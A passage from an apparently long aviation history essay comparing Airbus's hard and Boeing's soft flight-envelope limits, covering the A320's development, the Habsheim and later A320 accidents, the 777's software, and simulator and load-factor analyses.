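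Thirteen years after Melvin's paper, Rogers argued for soft limits in a paper for the same association. The 777 had already been in service for four years, so he could not have been answering Boeing's questions. His paper shows that Boeing's rule suited some American pilots, which may be why people later assumed that pilots had asked for it.

### Showing pilots a design and asking them for one

For the flight controls, Boeing's and Airbus's documented methods were more alike than their reputations suggest, because each company let visiting pilots fly a design it had already developed. Boeing is known for asking airlines what they wanted, and Airbus for having to persuade them. That is fair for the cabin and the size of the aircraft.

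| | Airbus's A300 trials | Boeing's 757 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Date | From 1983, before the A320's launch | Summer 1992, some 20 months after the 777's launch |
| Outside pilots | 48, from airlines and authorities | From customers and regulators, number not given |
| Control on trial | Sidestick | Column |
| Limits on trial | Hard | Soft |

Airbus had not yet committed to the A320, so it could have dropped its system more easily than Boeing could if the pilots had hated it. By the time of the 757 flights, Boeing had already sold the 777. It could still adjust forces and settings, and might have changed more, but a different control would have been an expensive surprise for customers. The earlier reviews and simulator sessions would have been a better time for pilots to object. Boeing did much the same on the 787, inviting the international federation of pilots' associations to take part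 in the design. FlightGlobal quotes the aircraft's assistant chief pilot as saying Boeing wanted the flight deck to link back to the 777's.

Flying a working aircraft lets pilots judge forces and responses that they could hardly imagine from a questionnaire. It also favours the design being demonstrated, because the host picks the manoeuvres, explains the system and answers objections, and a pilot who expected something strange may be pleased simply to find it easy. The visitors' approval of the A300's sidestick did not mean that they would have picked it over a well-designed column.

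An open question asked in advance avoids this problem but favours what people already know. In January 1990 the A320 was the only airliner with sidesticks in regular service, and it had been flying passengers for less than two years. Most pilots at the eight partner airlines knew the sidestick only from reading about it or seeing it. If Boeing had simply asked them which control they wanted, a large majority would probably have chosen the column, whatever the merits of the sidestick.

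The wording of a question about limits could matter even more. Most pilots would probably say yes if asked whether they should have final authority in an emergency. Many of them might also say yes if asked whether they want controls they could pull to the stop without fear of stalling or breaking the aircraft. The two answers conflict only when a pilot needs more than the limit allows.

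## Commercial reasons in company histories and engineers' recollections

Airbus and Boeing both had commercial reasons for their choice of controls that had little to do with flight limits, because their airline customers trained the crews and usually owned other types already. The evidence for these reasons comes mostly from company histories and retired managers' recollections.

Airbus's account has one good outside check, IRSEM's *Les programmes Airbus*, a French official history that the defence procurement agency printed in 2005, though the book is not fully independent of the company. Its author, evidently Georges Ville, was Airbus's finance director from 1974 until the mid-1980s and later helped to run Aérospatiale's aircraft division. He admits to a great passion for Airbus, and Roger Béteille, the company's general manager from 1969 to 1985, read and corrected the draft. Where the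 book agrees with Airbus, both accounts may rely on the same people's memories, so the disagreements are more useful.

### A newcomer facing the 737

At the end of 1984 Airbus had about 15% of the world market and had delivered only wide-bodies. Its new A320 would compete with the 737-300, a modernised version of a type Boeing had been selling since the 1960s. According to IRSEM, Béteille would launch the A320 only if it was clearly different from the 737-300. He wanted 150 seats instead of 140, twice the range, and more advanced technology than the A310's.

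The A320 also had to sell in large numbers. Airbus had expected the A300 and the A310 to break even at 360 deliveries, but it assumed 600 for the A320. By the time the first A320 entered service, airlines were already flying 500 of the 737-300. An airline that owned 737s had little reason to retrain its crews and stock new spare parts for an aircraft that was no better.

This is a convincing reason for new technology in general, but new technology did not automatically sell. Airlines at first refused to pay extra for the A320's cabin, which was wider than Boeing's. Neither IRSEM nor Airbus's own history names an airline that bought the A320 for its flight limits.

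The two histories differ on how many A320s airlines had ordered by its launch. Airbus reports more than 80 firm orders from five customers. IRSEM lists 50 aircraft for the same five airlines, including 25 for Air France. Airbus also mentions options, 25 for Air France and three for British Caledonian. Adding these to IRSEM's figure gives 78, so Airbus probably counts options as orders.

### What the governments wanted

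European governments paid for much of the A320's development. France lent Aérospatiale 75% of the cost of the French share. Aérospatiale was to repay the loan over 600 deliveries, then pay a royalty on each later aircraft. Britain lent British Aerospace £250 million, and Germany financed all of its share.

French governments also had an industrial motive. From 1976 the French side wanted a 150-seat aircraft as an outlet for the CFM56, an engine that France's SNECMA was building with General Electric. Prime ministers spoke in favour of the aircraft at five Paris air shows between 1975 and 1983. An older worry was that Europe was falling behind in advanced industries. IRSEM connects Airbus with *Le Défi américain* (The American Challenge), a 1967 bestseller by the journalist Jean-Jacques Servan-Schreiber, which called for investment in electronics, computing and civil aircraft.

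An airliner controlled by computers suited this policy well, but the disputes IRSEM describes between governments and partner companies were about engines, finance and who would build which part. Industrial policy explains how Airbus could afford a risky new system, and perhaps why it wanted one, but not why the system should stop a pilot from exceeding 2.5 g.

The French state did help overcome flight crews' opposition to the new controls. French crews revolted against the A320, fearing that it would take away their authority over the flight, and Charles Fiterman, the transport minister, had to intervene to calm those at the national airlines. But Ziegler remembered that the airline pilots who tried the A300 testbed all liked it. Both accounts may be accurate, since the visiting pilots had flown the system and most of the protesters presumably had not. French crews were also fighting the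 move to two-pilot cockpits, which eliminated flight engineers' jobs. Even so, the visitors' approval is poor evidence of what pilots in general thought.

### Why the small aircraft came first

Some managers at Airbus wanted to build the long-range A330 and A340 before the A320. Béteille, quoted in Airbus's company history, gave two reasons for starting with the smaller aircraft. Airlines needed it sooner, and a large step in technology such as fly-by-wire was less risky on a short-haul aircraft. "Correcting a mistake is much cheaper," he said, and experience builds up faster because it flies more often.

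If 100 short-haul aircraft each make six flights a day, they make 219,000 flights a year, while 100 long-haul aircraft averaging one and a half flights a day make about 55,000. A fault in the control laws for take-off and landing would therefore show up about four times as quickly in the short-haul fleet.

Airbus launched the A330 and A340 in June 1987, before it had that experience. The A320 had been flying for a little over three months, and no airline had received one. The new aircraft were to use the A320's flight control system and cockpit, apart from the engine controls. Airbus could still use service experience to improve the details before the A340 reached airlines in 1993, but it had decided without it to use the system throughout the family. Béteille's argument is sound engineering, and he may well have made it at the time, but the schedule shows that Airbus followed it only in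 part.

He also remembered the choice of the A320 as "a smooth one", which may be true of the managers in Toulouse. In Germany, however, Lufthansa preferred the 737, the manufacturers wanted to build more wide-bodies, and the state secretary for aerospace opposed new spending, according to IRSEM. Franz Josef Strauss, the Bavarian politician who chaired Airbus's supervisory board, did not win over the German government until the end of 1983.

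### Ziegler and the long programme

Airbus called Béteille instrumental in developing the A320's controls (Airbus 2019) and, when it announced Ziegler's death, called him instrumental in introducing them (Airbus 2021).

Ziegler flew fighters in the French Air Force for ten years, studied aeronautical engineering, and became a military test pilot. According to IRSEM, he was the chief pilot on the Mirage G8, an experimental swing-wing fighter. His father, Henri Ziegler, ran Airbus from 1970 to 1975. Airbus dates the son's arrival to 1972, while the French history dates it to 1970. Either way, he left military flying before the F-16 and the Mirage 2000 first flew, so he cannot have learned to trust limiters by flying those aircraft in service.

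He had long wanted to automate more. While Airbus was designing the first A300, he asked Béteille whether the aircraft could do without a flight engineer, and Béteille answered "definitely not now, but later we'll consider it". When he proposed fly-by-wire for the A320, Béteille agreed. FlightGlobal, which interviewed him after he retired, called him the initiator "if not the inventor" of the idea at Airbus.

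According to Ziegler, Airbus still had to persuade the airlines after the A300 trials. Airbus and its training organisation tried to teach the first A320 customers how the aircraft differed from others, but the customers did not always listen. He put this down to Airbus's youth and lack of authority.

The dates in IRSEM show how much of the work was under way before he had charge of engineering.

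| Year | Work on the controls | Ziegler's post at Airbus |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Engineers decide to move from Concorde's analogue system to a digital one | Director of certification |
| 1975 | Research on cockpit layout begins, which later includes the sidestick | Director of certification |
| 1977–78 | Aérospatiale works on its own A200 airliner project; Concorde flies with digital controls and a sidestick | Director of flights and customer support from 1977 |
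| 1983 | Trials begin on the A300 | Director of flights and customer support |
| 1984 | Airbus launches the A320 | Director of flights and customer support |
| 1985 | Development continues | Technical director |

The case for the sidestick in this research was practical. Pilots had needed the leverage of a central column to move heavy controls, but with electrical signals they no longer did. A small stick at the side gave them a clearer view of the instruments and more room to move. Concorde's fly-by-wire system was too expensive for the first Airbus types, and the technology became practical once digital computers were suitable for use in aircraft.

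Aérospatiale's engineers had worked on digital controls for about ten years before the A320's launch, and Béteille, who made the decision, was a former flight test engineer. It is therefore misleading to credit fly-by-wire as a whole to one man's conviction.

The French history probably overcorrects by saying too little about Ziegler. Its index lists him for a single footnote and Béteille for some thirty passages. Ville had been a finance director and then an Aérospatiale manager, and he wanted the French design office to get credit. His saying so little about an Airbus test pilot is no more neutral than a company obituary's praise for that pilot.

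Ziegler probably had the most influence on the limits themselves. IRSEM traces the computers, the control laws and the sidestick back to the 1970s, but does not record who decided that the pilot should be unable to override the protection. The first flights clearly known to have included the A320's protections were on the A300, when Ziegler was responsible for flights. Airbus's obituary of him lists envelope protection among the possibilities he saw in digital controls, and Malinge, who worked for him, remembered his conviction. These accounts all date from later. A memorandum from before 1983 in which Ziegler argued for hard limits would be much better evidence.

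### The weight argument

Both companies could save weight by replacing cables with wires. Airbus lists lower weight, and so lower fuel consumption, among the aims of the A320's new technology, and IEEE Spectrum reports that the 777's designers could use lighter wing and tail structures without heavy cables, pulleys and brackets. Neither gives a figure for the weight saved. IRSEM attributes the A320's lighter structure to composites, which made up about 15% of it, and to new aluminium alloys.

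Weight may have been an important reason to use fly-by-wire, but removing a cable saves the same weight whether or not the pilot can override the computer. Airbus also did not take the structural weight saving that the rules allow with a hard limit.

### Boeing's fleet and its pilots

Long before it launched the 777, Boeing was designing for pilots who already flew its aircraft. *Boeing 757/767 Commonality Design Philosophy* (1981) describes how the company gave two new airliners, one narrow-bodied and one wide-bodied, the same flight deck layout and similar handling. Pilots who qualified on one would be able to fly the other, provided both had the same number of crew. More than 80% of the replaceable units in the flight management system were also interchangeable, so airlines needed fewer spares. Hancock (1981) noted in *757/767 Flight Crew Interface* that this commonality opened the way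 to a common type rating, a single pilot qualification for both aircraft.

These papers were written before either aircraft entered airline service and nine years before the 777's launch. They are better evidence of motive than later recollections because knowledge of how the 777 turned out could not have influenced them. However, they cover commonality in general and do not discuss override.

The 777 began as the 767-X, a development of the 767. Several of its customers had bought Boeings for years. British Airways ordered 757s in 1978 and 767s in 1987, then chose the 777 over the Airbus A330 in 1991. IRSEM finds these orders puzzling because the airline had justified the 767 by its British engines, then bought the 777 with American ones. The airline's crews were familiar with Boeing cockpits, which is at least as plausible an explanation, but IRSEM does not consider it.

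The 777 was Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner, so its designers could have chosen a new controller and a new way of flying without breaking with an earlier fly-by-wire type. They did have to match the conventional controls of the 757, 767 and 747-400. The 777's wheel gave "no overt clues" that the aircraft was fly-by-wire, according to FlightGlobal's *The 777-300 handles like a smaller, lighter aircraft*, although it could be smaller than on older types because the pilot no longer needed the leverage.

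Ten years after the 777's launch, airlines limited how far Boeing could change the cockpit of the 767-400ER, a longer 767. Aerospace Online's *767-400ER Flight Deck Upgrade* (2000) reports that an entirely new cockpit "was not an option". Airlines insisted that the plane share a type rating with the 757s and 767s they already had. The 777 was a new type with its own rating, so Boeing had more freedom there, but it faced pressure from the same kind of customer.

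In 2000 Boeing claimed that training pilots for the 777 cost 18 to 32% less than for competing aircraft, saving $180,000 to $315,000 per aircraft, and took 22 days instead of 26 to 29. At those rates, training crews for a competitor's aircraft would cost about $1 million per aircraft. By Boeing's figures the 777 course was 15 to 24% shorter, so shorter courses alone do not account for the highest claimed saving. Boeing did not state which aircraft the trainees had flown before, and a comparison based on pilots moving from an A320 to an A330 might well have favoured Airbus.

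The amounts were modest, since $315,000 is 0.6% of IRSEM's $50 million price for an A300 in the early 1980s. Boeing gave the amounts in its Farnborough statement, five years after the 777 entered service. They show how the company defended its cockpit, but they are weak evidence of why it designed the cockpit that way.

### How commonality led to opposite choices

Engineers can make different aircraft feel alike by adjusting the gains in their control laws, so that the same stick movement produces nearly the same manoeuvre in a 75-tonne A320 and a 250-tonne A340. The same method would let a 777 feel like a 767.

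Commonality is worth more when more aircraft and pilots share it. In 1984, Airbus had only a small fleet to match. Airlines had placed net orders for 328 of its wide-bodies since 1978, all with conventional control columns. Airbus lost commonality with those aircraft when it gave the A320 a sidestick, but it could use the same sidestick in everything it built later. Boeing had built more than 7,700 jet airliners in six families before the 777. A new way of flying would have made the 777 unfamiliar to its customers' crews, and any benefit would have come only with later aircraft.

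Each company could therefore follow the same commercial principle and reach the opposite design. It is harder to establish how far Airbus reasoned this way in 1984. Béteille wanted a family of aircraft. Airbus quotes him as saying he was convinced that the company "would never take off with a single aircraft", because customers would wonder whether it would last. In September 1978 he set out the numbering scheme that produced the names A310 and A320. But a range of aircraft sizes does not require a shared way of flying. Both Airbus and IRSEM describe easy transfer of pilots between types as something fly-by-wire made possible, which could mean it was either an original aim or a welcome result. The clearest evidence of intent is the 1987 decision to reuse the A320's controls on the A330 and A340.

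The existing aircraft family limited what later designers could change. Alain Garcia, who succeeded Ziegler as head of engineering, told FlightGlobal that Airbus would keep "the basics", meaning the pilots' controls, standard across its types and improve the technology behind them.

Commonality explains the choice between column and sidestick much better than it explains whether pilots could override the limits. Airbus could have used soft limits throughout its new family, and Boeing could have combined hard limits with a familiar column. The choice of controller may still have indirectly influenced the choice of limits, if Rogers was right that soft limits suit a column better than a sidestick.

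## Early A320 accidents and the dispute over computer authority

On 26 June 1988, a few months after airlines began flying the A320, one hit trees in front of an air show crowd at Habsheim, in eastern France, killing three of the 136 people on board. Three more fatal A320 crashes followed by the end of 1993, at Bangalore, near Strasbourg and at Warsaw. Many journalists and pilots blamed the computers, and Habsheim became their best-known example of an aircraft overriding its pilot.

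### The flypast at Habsheim

Michel Asseline, the captain, ran Air France's A320 training division. While taxiing out, he told the first officer his plan. He would fly over the airfield at 100 feet with the landing gear and flaps out, and let the aircraft slow down until it reached the largest angle of attack the computers allowed. The first officer would add enough thrust to hold the height, then go to full power when Asseline told him to. Asseline also planned to switch off alpha floor, so that it would not automatically add thrust and disrupt the slow pass.

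Neither pilot had made a demonstration flight before, and they first saw the paperwork that morning. Air France allowed demonstration passes at 100 feet, although French rules set a minimum of 170. The pilots found the airfield late and descended with the engines at idle. The crowd stood beside a 640-metre grass strip, and a forest with trees about 12 metres (39 feet) tall began 60 metres beyond the strip's end.

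The investigating commission used the flight recorders to reconstruct the last seconds of the flight in the Bureau Enquêtes-Accidents' *Final Report concerning the accident which occurred on June 26th 1988*, which it approved in November 1989.

| Seconds before the trees | Height | Airspeed | Engine speed | Captain's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 ft | 151 knots | Idle (29%) | Descends at about 600 feet per minute |
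| 17 | 50 ft | 141 knots | Idle | Still descends, more slowly |
| 13 | 40 ft | 132 knots | Idle | Starts to level off |
| 5 | 32 ft | 122 knots | Idle | Pushes the thrust levers fully forward |
| 1 | About 30 ft | 112 knots | 67% | Holds the stick fully back |
| 0 | About 30 ft | 114 knots | 83 to 84% | Holds the stick fully back |

The commission could not tell whether Asseline went below 100 feet on purpose. It thought the short strip and small control tower might have made him believe he was higher. But a synthetic voice was calling out the heights, and the first officer told him when they reached 100 feet.

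In training, pilots had flown this manoeuvre with the engines already at high power to hold the aircraft level, so full power made it climb at once. At Habsheim the engines were idling. They took four seconds to go from 29% to 67% of full speed and one more to reach 83%. The certification rules allowed eight seconds for engines to produce enough thrust for a go-around. Asseline pushed the levers forward as he passed the control tower, 310 metres from the forest. At an average of 117 knots, or 60 metres per second, he had 5.2 seconds before reaching the forest, which matches the recorder data.

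### What the computers did with the captain's commands

About four seconds before the aircraft hit the trees, its angle of attack reached 14.5° and the protection took over from the normal pitch law. From then on the stick commanded an angle of attack, up to a maximum of 17.5°. Asseline was holding the stick partway back. He began to pull harder about two seconds before impact and had it fully back in the last second. The angle of attack reached about 15°.

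Asseline, the captain, said that the computers had limited his orders and prevented the aircraft from climbing. The computers did limit him in the sense that the protection was active and would not have let him exceed an angle of attack of 17.5°. But the aircraft hit the trees before reaching that limit, so being able to override it would not have helped him. The commission calculated that pulling back faster or earlier could have raised the angle above 15°. That would also have added drag, and the aircraft would still have hit the trees unless he had applied engine power sooner. The commission did not say by how much it would have failed to clear them.

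An aircraft in level flight at its minimum speed has no lift to spare for a pull-up. Alpha floor would not have prevented the crash either. It does not work below 100 feet, and it activates at an angle of attack of 15°, which the aircraft reached only after Asseline had pushed the thrust levers forward.

The commission checked for faults by repeating the approach in a simulator and flying similar manoeuvres in another A320. In the flight test, the angle of attack rose by 1° in the last two seconds, almost exactly as it had at Habsheim. This is good evidence that the accident aircraft worked as Airbus had designed it. But the commission compared it only with other A320s, so the tests cannot show whether a different control law would have done better.

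The commission also thought that the A320's new features might have made Asseline overconfident, which complicates Airbus's case for hard limits. Briere and colleagues defended those limits because they let pilots react without hesitation. At Habsheim, Asseline flew towards the limit without hesitation, but too low and with too little thrust to recover. A 777 pilot could be overconfident too, but would have had to pull the column with increasing force to fly so slowly.

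The commission recommended that air show flights be better prepared and carry no passengers, and that A320 training remind pilots that the protections do not remove the aircraft's performance limits. None of its recommendations concerned the control laws. Ten days after the crash, according to a ministerial reply in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, the government barred airliners from air shows unless they had special permission.

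### Doubts about the recorders

Asseline also disputed the engine data, claiming that he had applied power earlier than the recorder showed and that the engines had not responded. Technicians had at first misread eight seconds of the flight data, probably because of a fold in the tape or dust on it, and their software had left out four of those seconds. Later readings recovered all the data, but the gap encouraged suspicions of tampering. A Swiss forensic institute later claimed that someone might have switched the recorders.

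In March 1991 Airbus published a detailed reply to the television programmes that had taken up these claims, arguing that their investigator had misaligned two of the recordings. Airbus was defending its own product, but the commission had better evidence on the engines. It measured their speed from the flight data, the cockpit voice recording and the soundtrack of a spectator's video, and the three agreed. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that the recorders were switched, because the video was made independently of them.

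In 1997 a French court convicted Asseline and four others of involuntary manslaughter. The verdict concerned their conduct and did not settle whether hard limits were a good idea.

### Bangalore, Strasbourg and Warsaw

The next three accidents had even less to do with envelope protection. In February 1990 an A320 approaching Bangalore flew too low and too slowly and crashed short of the runway, killing 92 people. Angle-of-attack protection can keep an aircraft in that position from stalling, but it cannot provide height or instant thrust. In January 1992 an A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg at night, killing 87 people. The pilots had probably confused two autopilot modes. The same knob set either an angle or a rate of descent, so a setting meant as 3.3° could command 3,300 feet per minute. A descent that steep can stay well inside the flight envelope. The inquiry published its findings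 in the French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), and the excerpt in Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992* includes the commission's view that the design of these autopilot controls could have contributed. At Warsaw in September 1993 an A320 ran off the end of the runway, killing two people. Its computers had delayed the spoilers and reverse thrust because the sensors did not yet show the aircraft firmly on the ground. The computers did withhold something the pilots had asked for, but because of a safeguard against braking in the air, not a flight limit.

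Critics could still group the accidents, since in each case pilots and computers had not worked together as the designers intended. But there were too few accidents to tell much about the design. Two Aérospatiale engineers reported in 1993 that more than 360 A320s had flown over 1.5 million hours. If three fatal accidents happened in that time, the average is one in 500,000 hours, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 170,000 hours to one in 2.4 million.

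The crashes that matter for judging hard limits are those that happened because a pilot could not exceed a limit, and none of the four is a clear case. Even with no such crash in 1.5 million hours, the true rate could be as high as one in 500,000 hours at the 95% confidence level. Accident reports also leave out flights that a hard limit may have saved, because those landed safely and were not investigated. Habsheim revealed that designers had underestimated the danger of overconfidence, but the four accidents could not show which type of limit was safer.

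### Airbus, the pilots and the press

Both sides took positions before the investigators had done much work. Two days after Habsheim, the Los Angeles Times (1988) quoted a senior Airbus official, Robert Alizart, as saying the first findings went "a long way toward vindicating the A-320". The prosecutor had said he could not completely rule out technical failure, and the commission did not hold its first full session until the following day. Soon afterwards, an article in *Science* suggested that a computer failure might have caused the crash.

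Representatives of pilots' associations also blamed the computers. Other pilots defended the aircraft, including a chief pilot at Lufthansa, who argued that digital controls made flying safer and that humans would remain the more flexible decision-makers. In a 1991 public statement, Airbus complained that parts of the media had drawn conclusions "before hearing all the facts". Ziegler told an interviewer that flying was artificial and would not work without computers.

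Press coverage often treated all Airbus aircraft alike. In 1994 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* counted twelve Airbus wrecks since 1987, with 815 casualties, and asked whether the "flying computers" were overburdening pilots. The four A320 accidents had killed 184 people, so most of the casualties must have been on other Airbus types, mainly the A300 and A310, which had conventional control columns. Those aircraft also had a good deal of automation, so the magazine's question was reasonable, but the total was not evidence against hard limits.

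Airbus was also inconsistent about comparing safety records. In letters published by FlightGlobal, one of its press managers called it "inappropriate to generalise about aircraft accidents", while readers criticised Jean Pierson, who ran the company, for comparing the records of the 737 and the A320.

Some of the stories about the A320 were probably false. AviationPros' *Fly-by-wire Primer* (2000), an article edited from an Airbus magazine, describes tales of A320s stuck in a holding pattern or unable to descend, but reports that research with many operators found no record of either. Airbus had an interest in that result, but it also gave a technical reason, that pilots could always select a basic heading or vertical speed mode. The belief that the computers caused the Habsheim crash has lasted longer, and a television documentary was still exploring it in 2010.

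### The American debate over the 777's software

When the 777 entered service in June 1995, American critics worried more about whether its computers could be tested properly than about whether pilots could override them. According to The Seattle Times' *Computer With Wings* (1995), Boeing received the final flight control software 11 months late and only four weeks before it delivered the first aircraft. Boeing had planned to have three teams write separate programs for the primary flight computers, but after delays it had one team write a single program to run on different makes of processor. The different processors guard against a faulty chip but not against a mistake in the program.

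FAA officials disagreed about how far they could vouch for the 777's safety. Anthony Broderick, a senior official, called it the safest airplane ever delivered. Mike DeWalt, the agency's software expert, said he could confirm that Boeing had followed the FAA's procedures but could not say that the software was safe. Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, wanted designers to rely less on software in hazardous systems.

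Flight tests showed that the 777's computers could take control away from pilots even without hard limits. The primary flight computers compared the rudder's position with the position they had commanded and shut the rudder down if the two differed too much. On several early flights the tail flexed, the readings differed by about 2°, and the computers cut off all rudder control. Engineers fixed this by allowing a larger difference. Pilots could override the bank protection, which was a soft limit, but they could not have overridden this shutdown because it was a fault check.

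Boeing's approach also made the aircraft's behaviour beyond the limit more important, because a pilot can stall a 777 in its normal mode by pulling hard enough. Boeing therefore had to make the stall manageable. In September 1994 John Cashman, the chief test pilot, found that the 777 could roll sharply and dive several thousand feet as it began to stall, and Boeing's engineers worked on changes to the control software.

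### Did the accidents influence the 777?

The dates leave room for some influence, but only from the first two accidents.

| Date | A320 | 777 |
|---|---|---|
| June 1988 | Habsheim crash | |
| November 1989 | Commission approves the Habsheim report | |
| January 1990 | | Boeing invites eight airlines to help define the aircraft |
| February 1990 | Bangalore crash | |
| October 1990 | | Launch |
| January 1992 | Strasbourg crash | |
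| Summer 1992 | | Pilots fly the soft limits on a modified 757 |
| September 1993 | Warsaw crash | |
| November 1993 | Strasbourg report | |
| June 1994 | | First flight |
| June 1995 | | Airline service |

The Habsheim crash happened 19 months before Boeing first met the airlines, and Boeing's engineers almost certainly knew about it. The Strasbourg crash came only months before the 757 trials, and the Warsaw crash came after them. But Boeing's interest in how pilots should fly with computers predated the A320 crashes, since it was already studying new controls for the 7J7 in 1987.

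No known Boeing statement gives an A320 accident as a reason for the override. Bartley, Glende and Santoni cited what pilots were used to, and in 2000 Boeing cited the pilot's final authority. A manufacturer might avoid mentioning a competitor's crashes in public, so internal records from 1988 to 1992 would be better evidence. A close reading of the Habsheim report would have given Boeing's engineers little support for an override.

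Airbus kept its hard limits throughout the accidents and the dispute. Its clearest change to the control software came after an A320 began to oscillate during an attempted landing at Washington in April 1995. Airbus made the aircraft less sensitive to the pilot's commands, but the incident concerned ordinary handling, not the limits.

The Seattle Times reported in 1995 that Peter Mellor, a critic of the A320 and the software specialist who had compared editions of its manual, had recently briefed Boeing on the aircraft's digital system. Pilots had flown the 777's soft limits on the 757 three years earlier.

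## Simulator tests and expert reviews comparing the two designs

In the late 1990s the US Air Line Pilots Association flew the same emergency manoeuvre in an Airbus A330-200, which has hard limits, and a Boeing 777-300, which has soft limits. Neither maker's published trials include this comparison. The tests used real aircraft at the makers' flight test centres in Toulouse and Seattle. Rogers reported the results in 1999, in the same paper in which he argued for soft limits.

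### Pulling up from terrain

The manoeuvre was an escape from controlled flight into terrain, an accident in which a crew flies a working aircraft towards the ground without realising it. A ground-proximity warning gives the pilots 5 to 60 seconds, depending on the equipment. On an airliner with conventional controls, they apply full thrust, raise the nose at 3° per second to 15–20°, and hold it there until the stick shaker operates or the aircraft is clear of the terrain. The gentle rate keeps them from stalling the wing or overstressing the structure.

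Airbus recommended a much simpler procedure, in which pilots apply full thrust and pull the sidestick fully back. The computers then take the aircraft to the highest load factor or angle of attack they allow, and retract the speedbrakes if they are out. Boeing told 777 crews to apply full thrust, rotate to 20° and retract the speedbrakes themselves. According to Rogers, Boeing also meant them to rotate faster than 3° per second, although the written procedure did not include this. A marker on the pilots' display shows the highest safe pitch attitude when the aircraft is slow or has its flaps out.

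The team found that pulling the A330's stick fully back gave better and more consistent results than the 3° per second technique, with no greater risk of leaving the flight envelope. In the 777, a brisk pull to 17.5° also generally worked better than a gentle one. The 777's soft limits had no distinct advantage when pilots made a set input and accepted the aircraft's response. Pilots who had to aim for a target reached it sooner and more consistently in the Airbus.

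This result was awkward for a pilots' association that wanted an override, which makes it more believable. The team still preferred soft limits, but Rogers called that a subjective judgement, based on the chance of a situation the designers had not foreseen. He ranked the techniques in his conclusions but did not give the height differences between them.

The flights could not isolate the effect of the limits, because an A330 and a 777 also differ in weight, wings, engines and controls. For example, the automatic speedbrakes help the Airbus, and Boeing could have fitted them to the 777 without changing its soft limits, as Rogers recommended.

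He also found that no US airline flying these Airbus types taught its pilots to pull the stick fully back, because none thought it prudent. Briere and colleagues had defended hard limits on the grounds that they let pilots pull without hesitation, but American airlines were not training their crews to do so. The 777 pilots in the tests pulled abruptly without fear of stalling or overstressing the aircraft. They were evaluation pilots who knew what to expect, so it is uncertain whether an airline crew would have been as confident.

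### When an override can help

An override of the 2.5 g limit is useful only if the wing can produce more than 2.5 g. The greatest load factor it can produce depends on how far the speed V is above V_s, the stalling speed at 1 g:

*n*_max = (V / V_s)²

Setting *n*_max to 2.5 gives V = 1.58 V_s. For the airliner in the earlier example, which stalls at 130 knots, that is the same 206 knots as before. The table gives the formula's results for this airliner at other speeds.

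| Speed | Multiple of stalling speed | Greatest load factor | Gain from an override, up to 3.75 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 169 knots | 1.3 | 1.69 g | None |
| 206 knots | 1.58 | 2.5 g | None |
| 234 knots | 1.8 | 3.24 g | 0.74 g |
| 252 knots | 1.94 | 3.75 g | 1.25 g |
| 260 knots | 2.0 | 4.0 g | 1.25 g |

On approach with the flaps out, the 2 g limit matters only above 1.41 times the stalling speed, and airliners usually approach at about 1.3 times. At high altitude the formula overestimates the g available, because thin air and high Mach numbers reduce the lift the wing can produce before it buffets.

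At low speed, a hard limit on angle of attack keeps an aircraft slightly below its maximum lift. If the computers allowed 97% of that lift, an aircraft at 1.3 times its stalling speed would reach 1.64 g instead of 1.69 g. Over four seconds, the 0.05 g difference amounts to about 4 metres of height, which a pilot with a soft limit would gain only by holding almost exactly the right angle.

At higher speeds the stakes are larger. Suppose the same airliner is descending at 260 knots and 3,000 feet per minute towards a ridge one kilometre ahead, and the pilot pulls up into a 15° climb. If the speed stays constant and the load builds up at once, the results are:

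| Pull-up | Load factor | Height lost before levelling | Height above the starting point at the ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3° per second | 1.7 g | 17 m | 83 m |
| To the hard limit | 2.5 g | 8 m | 180 m |
| To ultimate load | 3.75 g | 4 m | 220 m |

Pulling to the hard limit instead of using the gentle technique gains 97 metres. Pulling to the load at which the structure may fail gains another 40, and a pilot who stopped at 3 g would gain only 22. The calculation also fits Rogers's observation that the soft limits allowed faster rotation and more g, so the aircraft spent less time below the height at which it began the manoeuvre, but did not necessarily lose less height. The variation between one pull and the next would easily hide a difference of 4 metres.

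Forty metres could still save an aircraft. Evans writes that only about 100 feet, or 30 metres, separates survival from death in most accidents of this kind. By that measure, however, the gentle technique looks worse than the hard limit. The crew of an American Airlines 757 that hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995 had pulled up in response to the warning. In a passage Rogers quotes, the investigators estimated that an aircraft held perfectly at the angle that triggers the stick shaker could have been climbing 300 feet above the point of impact. Rogers thought a fly-by-wire design might have made a difference. Either type of limit could have helped the pilots find that angle.

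### Recovering from a steep dive

Overriding the g limit saves more height in a steeper dive. At 389 knots, pulling 3.75 g instead of 2.5 g saves 155 metres in a 30° dive, as calculated earlier, and about 490 metres in a 60° dive. Rogers supports this part of his case with a simulated upset in a Boeing 727, which has conventional controls. The pilot recovered at a peak of 3.5 to 4 g, lost more than 5,000 feet and levelled out less than 5,000 feet above the ground. With a limit of 2.5 g, the loss would have been significantly greater. This is a good argument for allowing the extra g once an aircraft is in such a dive, but it does not show that a fly-by-wire airliner would have entered one, since both the A320 and the 777 resist the bank and overspeed that lead to it.

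Rogers also thought the structural margin might be larger than 3.75 g on a light aircraft. An A320 weighing 169,750 pounds carries 636,562 pounds at ultimate load. Once it has burned down to 130,000 pounds, it would need 4.9 g to reach the same total. But Alain Garcia, then Airbus's head of engineering, told him that no engineering analysis supported that figure. Parts other than the wing matter too. An engine or a seat weighs the same however much fuel is aboard, so at 4.9 g its mountings would have to carry 4.9 times its weight. Rogers therefore asked for research into a limit that would vary with weight, speed and centre of gravity.

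### Thrust in windshear

In January 1999 Harry Walker, a United Airlines test pilot, and two United captains flew windshear encounters in an A320 simulator with two engine ratings about 10% apart. The stronger engines reduced the average height loss from 495 feet to 395 in one windshear and from 185 feet to 120 in another. A similar test simulated the 777 with engines of 74,000 and 90,000 pounds of thrust, and the stronger engines reduced the average loss in one take-off case from 380 feet to 200.

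The results varied a good deal. In the second A320 windshear, the aircraft with more thrust lost more airspeed. Even so, the results show that adding engine power helps near the stalling speed, where the aircraft cannot pull more g.

Boeing's rule that the pilot has final authority did not extend to the engines. On 777s with the lower thrust rating, the engine computers kept the crew from using the extra thrust the same engine could produce at its higher rating. On the McDonnell Douglas MD-90, pilots could push the thrust levers through a stop to get emergency thrust. An airline pilot worried about windshear might have gained more from such a stop than from being able to exceed 2.5 g.

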